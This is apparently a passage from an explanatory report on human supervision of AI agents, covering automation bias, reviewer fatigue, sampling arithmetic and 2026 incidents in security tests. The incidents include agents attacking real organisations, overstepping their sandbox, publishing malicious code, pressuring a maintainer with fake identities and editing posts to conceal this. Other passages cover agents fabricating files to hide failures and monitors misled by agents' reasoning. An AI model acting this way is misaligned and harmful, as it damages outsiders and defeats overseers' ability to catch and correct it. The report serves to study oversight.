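A rule that protects assistive use would draw the line after the third level, beyond which a doctor no longer approves each prescription. Liu and Liu assign a level to each task in its setting, not to the software as a whole. A hospital could let a system renew routine prescriptions by itself but only advise on chemotherapy. Liu and Liu think many uses may never need to go beyond the second or third level. Their scheme makes a limit easier to write down, but they have not tested whether different people would classify the same system the same way.

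Neither liability nor hospital rules would do much about what happens inside an AI laboratory. To address that, Aguirre mainly proposes a hard cap on the computing power anyone may use to train or run an AI system. The cap would apply whether or not the company sells the result. He thinks governments could enforce it because the specialised chips are made by only a handful of companies, which could build the limits into the hardware.

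### Can a rule survive competition?

A national law can at least put domestic rivals in the same position. If the law requires every bank to get human approval for large payments, no bank can gain an advantage by dropping it. Foreign competitors are harder to constrain, particularly if governments believe more autonomous AI will bring military power.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly signed, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call more cautiously, and that the White House pushed back. Goertzel, an AI researcher, doubts that the call was ever meant to succeed. The episode shows that rivals may say they want a common limit, but it is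 weak evidence that they would keep to one without a government to enforce it.

Developers build agents for reasons besides competition. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) attributes the preference for automation partly to economic incentives and partly to the intellectual culture of computer science. Research funders and universities could change that culture without an international agreement. Better assistive tools would also reduce what a country gives up by restricting agents, which would make a restriction easier to keep.

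How much a country gives up by restricting autonomous AI depends on which uses produce most of its value. If most of it comes from support chats, tax returns and software for ordinary businesses, governments can fairly easily allow agents there, with limited access, and still restrict the few uses that could lead to loss of control. AI research is the difficult case. In RAND's simulations, the largest gains come when agents do nearly all the research, and Bengio and colleagues see some of the greatest danger in agents that build better AI. If both are right, the most valuable use of autonomy is also among the most dangerous, so a rule against it would be both especially important and especially hard to keep. The rule would also have to cover work that companies do in private, so its success would depend on whether inspectors can measure how laboratories use their computing power.

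## Studies of how well people supervise AI

Requiring human approval protects people only if the approver notices mistakes and can stop them. Researchers have tested this by giving people wrong AI advice, measuring doctors' skills before and after they start using AI, and recording how programmers respond when an AI agent asks for permission.

### What a supervisor needs

Sienicki and Sienicki say real supervision requires a reviewer to have usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that supervisors must have the skill to judge the work, want to judge it well, and have employers who reward them for doing so.

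A pharmacist who approves prescriptions drafted by an AI system can't tell that a dose is too high without the patient's kidney results, and has no time to read the drafts if 400 arrive every hour. If a machine hands out the tablets before the pharmacist sees the draft, any objection comes too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this notification rather than control. It also warns that people who approve a general plan can't catch errors in the details. For example, a plan to delete old backups may be sensible, while the command that carries it out names the wrong folder.

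### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount information that contradicts it. People may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, so automation bias occurred in about 7% of assessments. The rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong, because the 560 also include cases where it was right. Time pressure didn't make these errors more common, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate.

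Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. Supervision could therefore get worse if an approval screen lets people accept with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject.

People also reject correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. One group followed wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. A supervisor who distrusts everything catches more faults but also blocks a lot of good work, which gives an employer a reason to remove the supervisor.

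Some laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that did not. Five of the nine had online workers do tasks they knew little about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work.

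Expertise and training don't remove the problem, though. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which wrong AI advice misled physicians who had been trained in how AI works. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, so nobody knows how large or lasting the harm is.

### Whether skills fade

A supervisor who can no longer do a task may not recognise when AI does it badly. The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days.

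*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

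The doctors may have searched less carefully because they had got used to the AI pointing things out. It seems unlikely that doctors with so much experience forgot what an adenoma looks like within three months. Something else may also have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but such adjustments can't account for every difference. The number of advanced adenomas (the more worrying kind) found per examination did not change.

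A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian levels in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

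| Doctors | Growths found before AI | Growths found without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change is statistically significant, and the apparent improvement among inexperienced doctors disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error excludes a relative fall as large as the Polish one, so the trial is evidence against rapid skill loss. A difference in design might explain the conflict. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days and may have relaxed because they expected it back.

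### How programmers supervise coding agents

Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve without reading.

To test whether people notice dangerous requests, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

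Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which software checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic also reported what would have happened if either the person or the software could have stopped each command.

| Who checks | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Person | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode | 937 of 1,053 (89.0%) |
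| Both | 943 of 1,053 (89.6%) |

The person adds almost nothing. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and people caught only six of those, or about 5%.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default in its product, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and programmers may read more carefully when their own data is at risk. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss, and the decline over a session matches users' reports of approval fatigue. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

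*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for those with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

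Interruptions are weak evidence that people catch dangerous actions. Users interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical context in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Some had received enough help to continue on their own. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction.

The data on other companies' agents are less reassuring, because people seem to be least involved in the work that is hardest to check. On the simplest tasks, 87% of actions through Anthropic's API had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none.

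### How oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems reinforce each other. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is happening. When something unusual goes wrong, the operator has to step in with less skill and less knowledge of the situation than someone who had been doing the work all along.

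Agents make supervision harder because they produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time but fail when the agent departs from the plan or the tests miss a fault.

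The danger grows if developers use people's approvals to train the next system. Suppose a tired reviewer approves confident one-page summaries but questions long reports that admit uncertainty. Training on those decisions would favour confident summaries, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the training counts each approval as a success.

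Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's |
| Decision design | Software checks what needs no judgement, and people review related actions together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors and counts how many the reviewer catches |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI |
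| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer has the right expertise and doesn't benefit from approving |

Planted errors are especially useful because they measure supervision directly. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, many real errors probably get through too. But monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to look for the planted errors and miss others. All six remedies take time or money, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the cost of oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents.

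One objection is that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorize. They argue a position and don't test the remedies together. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial also gives reason to doubt that using AI always erodes the skills needed to supervise it. Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger case on attention, which fell within a single session in Anthropic's test.

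### Reviewing 2,000 actions a day

Bengio and colleagues think human involvement matters most where wrong decisions can do serious harm, such as in finance, healthcare and policing. But they think it is often impractical because some decisions come too fast, as in chat services with millions of users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and says that as agents carry out longer chains of actions, approving each one becomes impossible for people.

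Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to read each one. Reading them all would take 16.7 hours, more than two people can do in an eight-hour day. One person could read a fifth of them in 3 hours and 20 minutes. If that person caught 90% of the faults in what they read, the review would stop 18% of all faults (0.2 × 0.9).

That figure doesn't apply to a system that hides its faults, because it assumes that faulty actions are as likely as others to be read and that their faults are about as easy to spot as ordinary mistakes. If the reviewer uses the agent's summaries to decide what to read, and the agent describes faulty actions as routine, the reviewer might read only 5% of them. If the agent has also invented test results to cover the faults, the reviewer might catch only 30% of the faults they read. The review would then stop 1.5% of faults. Choosing actions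 at random would raise this to 6%, but no method of selection helps a reviewer recognize that a test result was invented.

Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents already conceal failures, for example by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

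Random checks are better at exposing a pattern than at stopping a particular action. If an agent makes one ordinary fault a day, a reviewer who has an 18% chance of catching each one has an 86% chance of catching at least one within ten days. If the faults are hidden and the reviewer has only a 6% chance of catching each one, this falls to 46%. That may still be enough to discover that a bookkeeping agent is unreliable, but not to prevent a single action that does irreversible damage.

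### Reviewing less, but choosing better

The reviewer could spend the same 3 hours and 20 minutes on the actions that matter most. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that only 0.8% of actions through Anthropic's API appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 16 of the 2,000 actions would be irreversible, and the reviewer could spend more than 12 minutes on each. The Singapore Consensus recommends more review for actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse.

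This approach depends on sorting the actions correctly. Claude made the 0.8% estimate by assessing actions one at a time, but several harmless-looking steps can add up to serious damage. An agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder in the morning and make the folder public in the afternoon. A system that hides its faults would also have reason to make dangerous actions look minor, so the agent shouldn't do the sorting.

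Narrow permissions avoid some of this problem because they don't depend on anyone's attention. If the payment software refuses any transfer above $100, it will block a larger one even when a misleading summary has convinced the supervisor to approve it. Bengio and colleagues write that restricting an agent's access to files or the internet makes it much easier to oversee, but that this isn't always possible when the agent's job requires it to act in the outside world. For example, an agent that books flights has to be able to spend money.

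In software, formal verification can replace some human reading of code. The AI writes a proof, and a separate program checks every step. The result of that check doesn't depend on the AI's tone or on any test results it invents. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Verification on this scale used to require too much labor to be practical. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

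People still have to decide what to prove and carefully read the statement being proved. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error, as long as they do one thing at a time and their input stays below a set size. Reading those conditions is much quicker than reading all the code. Proof suits properties that people can state exactly, such as never writing outside the assigned memory, but it is far less useful for judging whether a refund is fair or a diagnosis sensible.

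### Withdrawing review in stages

The Singapore Consensus also proposes relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability. A pilot in Utah that began in October 2026 shows what relaxing them gradually can look like. It lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

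| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The scheme combines narrow permissions with careful review at the start, when people know least about how the system behaves. From the 101st patient on, though, a patient may start using the wrong cream before a physician sees the decision. This risk is tolerable for acne treatments, since most mistakes are mild and patients can stop the treatment.

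How much the early stages reveal depends on how carefully the physicians check the system's choices. Suppose the system makes a bad choice for 2% of patients. A physician who catches every bad choice has a 13% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients, but one who catches only half has a 37% chance. By the 500th patient, even the less careful physician would almost certainly have caught one.

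The same numbers would be much too small for a dangerous drug. A mistake that kills one patient in a thousand would probably not show up among the first 500, so a regulator could remove most of the review before anyone had seen the mistake.

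## Incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems during tests

In 2026 several AI companies and a British government institute discovered that agents working for hours without human review had attacked real people and organisations. The attacks happened during cybersecurity tests, in which an agent must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. They are among the few real cases that show what capable agents do when nobody approves their actions.

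On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three on 30 July, and in September the company disclosed a fourth that its first search had missed.

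### Four incidents at Anthropic

In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, the model could reach the open internet. The instructions didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had left off the cyber safeguards that come with its released models.

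In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that routinely check new packages. One of these firms leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into the firm's database.

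Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't break into its fictional target and found a real company with almost the same name. It attacked the company in four runs, and in the worst it downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule and broke into an unrelated organisation's system while looking for it.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times. During the run it also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

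### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that nothing they encountered was real. In September it revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now thinks the models showed biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could do harm).

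To test for bias, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. At one point it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the correct year, 2026.

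Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack. When researchers asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with added messages. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. A note from the operator prohibiting access stopped Opus 4.7 completely. These results suggest that a person can stop such an agent by stepping in at the right moment, and that rules given at the start of a long run are much less effective.

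A decision about usability may have been part of the cause. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks with no legitimate solution, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The other skipped this practice and was penalised during training for asking the user unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving out the practice tasks was a mistake and probably made the model worse. Other developers have the same incentive, because customers more easily notice an agent that keeps stopping to ask questions than one that is slightly too persistent.

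### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. In ten of these runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations, 19 times in total. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

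In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the behaviour severe. Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents.

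AISI had not told the agents not to attack outsiders, and a mistake in some of the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. Willison found the attacks unsurprising given the open internet connection and the missing safeguards. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where their instructions were sufficient to solve the task properly.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's researchers then tested whether the model would have behaved better had it known that its target was real. They restarted the run just before the model submitted the malicious code, this time with a simulated internet. They also edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued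 the attack in all 25 replays, although it usually said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. When the notes also told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, but three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

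Neither trend is certain. The newer Anthropic models may have behaved better only because they suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and NBC News reported in September that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite both companies' incidents as evidence that the problem affects several developers.

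### Could a person have stopped them?

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular was watching the four Anthropic incidents as they happened. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and nobody sent the model a message between its actions. Anthropic discovered the incidents only by searching old records, and the earliest, from January, came to light in August. When Anthropic disclosed the first three, the two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything.

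AISI was faster. The attacks took place between 25 and 28 July, and on 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. Monitoring designed to watch the tests could have caught the attacks sooner, but AISI had none.

| Case | When a person could have stepped in | What ended the run | Would approval of each step have prevented it? |
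|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, malicious package | During nearly 1,400 actions between reaching the internet and publishing | Session timed out | Probably, if the reviewer knew the internet was real |
| Opus 4.7, real company | During about 25 actions between finding the company and downloading user data | Company's system stopped responding | Only if the reviewer noticed that the company was real |
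| Research model | During about 140 actions between deciding the internet was fake and starting the break-in | The model recognised a real company | Uncertain, because the attack looked like the exercise |
| Early Opus 4.6 | When it first tried to give up | Computing budget ran out | Very probably, because the reviewer could have ended the task |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | Before it contacted the maintainer | AISI's staff | Probably, because fake identities are easy to recognise as out of bounds |

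The answers in the last column are judgements, since nobody reran the incidents with a human approver. In the first three cases, the reviewer would have needed to know that the agents could reach the internet, which Anthropic's staff didn't know. A reviewer who believed everything was simulated might have approved the package as a clever move in the exercise.

No person stopped any of the four Anthropic runs. The research model stopped by itself, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

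Two of the attacks allow a rough comparison of outcomes with and without human approval. The open-source project accepted new code only after its maintainer approved it, and the attack on it failed. PyPI published the malicious package without anyone approving it first, and 15 systems ran it. But the maintainer was reviewing one suspicious contribution to a familiar project, which is much easier than reviewing everything an agent does.

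Approving every step would be very slow, since the Mythos 5 run at Anthropic contained 1,881 actions. Even at one hour per run, reviewing the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search would take one person about 70 years of full-time work. A more practical rule would require approval only when an agent first contacts something outside the practice network. Under that rule, Mythos 5 would have needed approval at about its thirtieth action.

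Software could do some of the monitoring. Anthropic calculated that auto mode, the software check in Claude Code, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run looked much like a normal exercise.

Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the model's actions, it flagged about 50%. Human reviewers who rely on an agent's explanations could be misled in the same way, though Anthropic tested only software monitors.

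### The missing comparison

These few incidents happened in tests that instruct agents to attack computers. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the cyber safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks, and Anthropic and AISI could shut them down once they knew what was happening, so none of the incidents was a lasting loss of control.

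Some evidence points to similar behaviour outside security tests. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. Anthropic also gave its models simulated programming and data tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or crossing the limits of their environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none.

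The incidents don't show how often such agents do harm in general. At AISI, agents attacked outsiders in 8% of runs. The first three incidents at Anthropic involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rates differ partly because AISI gave every agent internet access and a very hard task, while Anthropic searched every run in which a model might have got online.

Both rates also describe agents that nobody was supervising. Neither organisation reports the rate for the same agents and tasks with a person approving their actions, which researchers would need to find out how much supervision helps. They could measure it safely in simulation by randomly assigning a human approver to half the runs. If approval halved the 60% attack rate from AISI's simulations of Mythos 5, about 40 runs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a halving from 8%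 would take about 550 runs in each group. The approvers would have to work full shifts, since people become less likely to catch dangerous requests as they review more requests. The researchers would also need to record how much legitimate work the approvers blocked or delayed.
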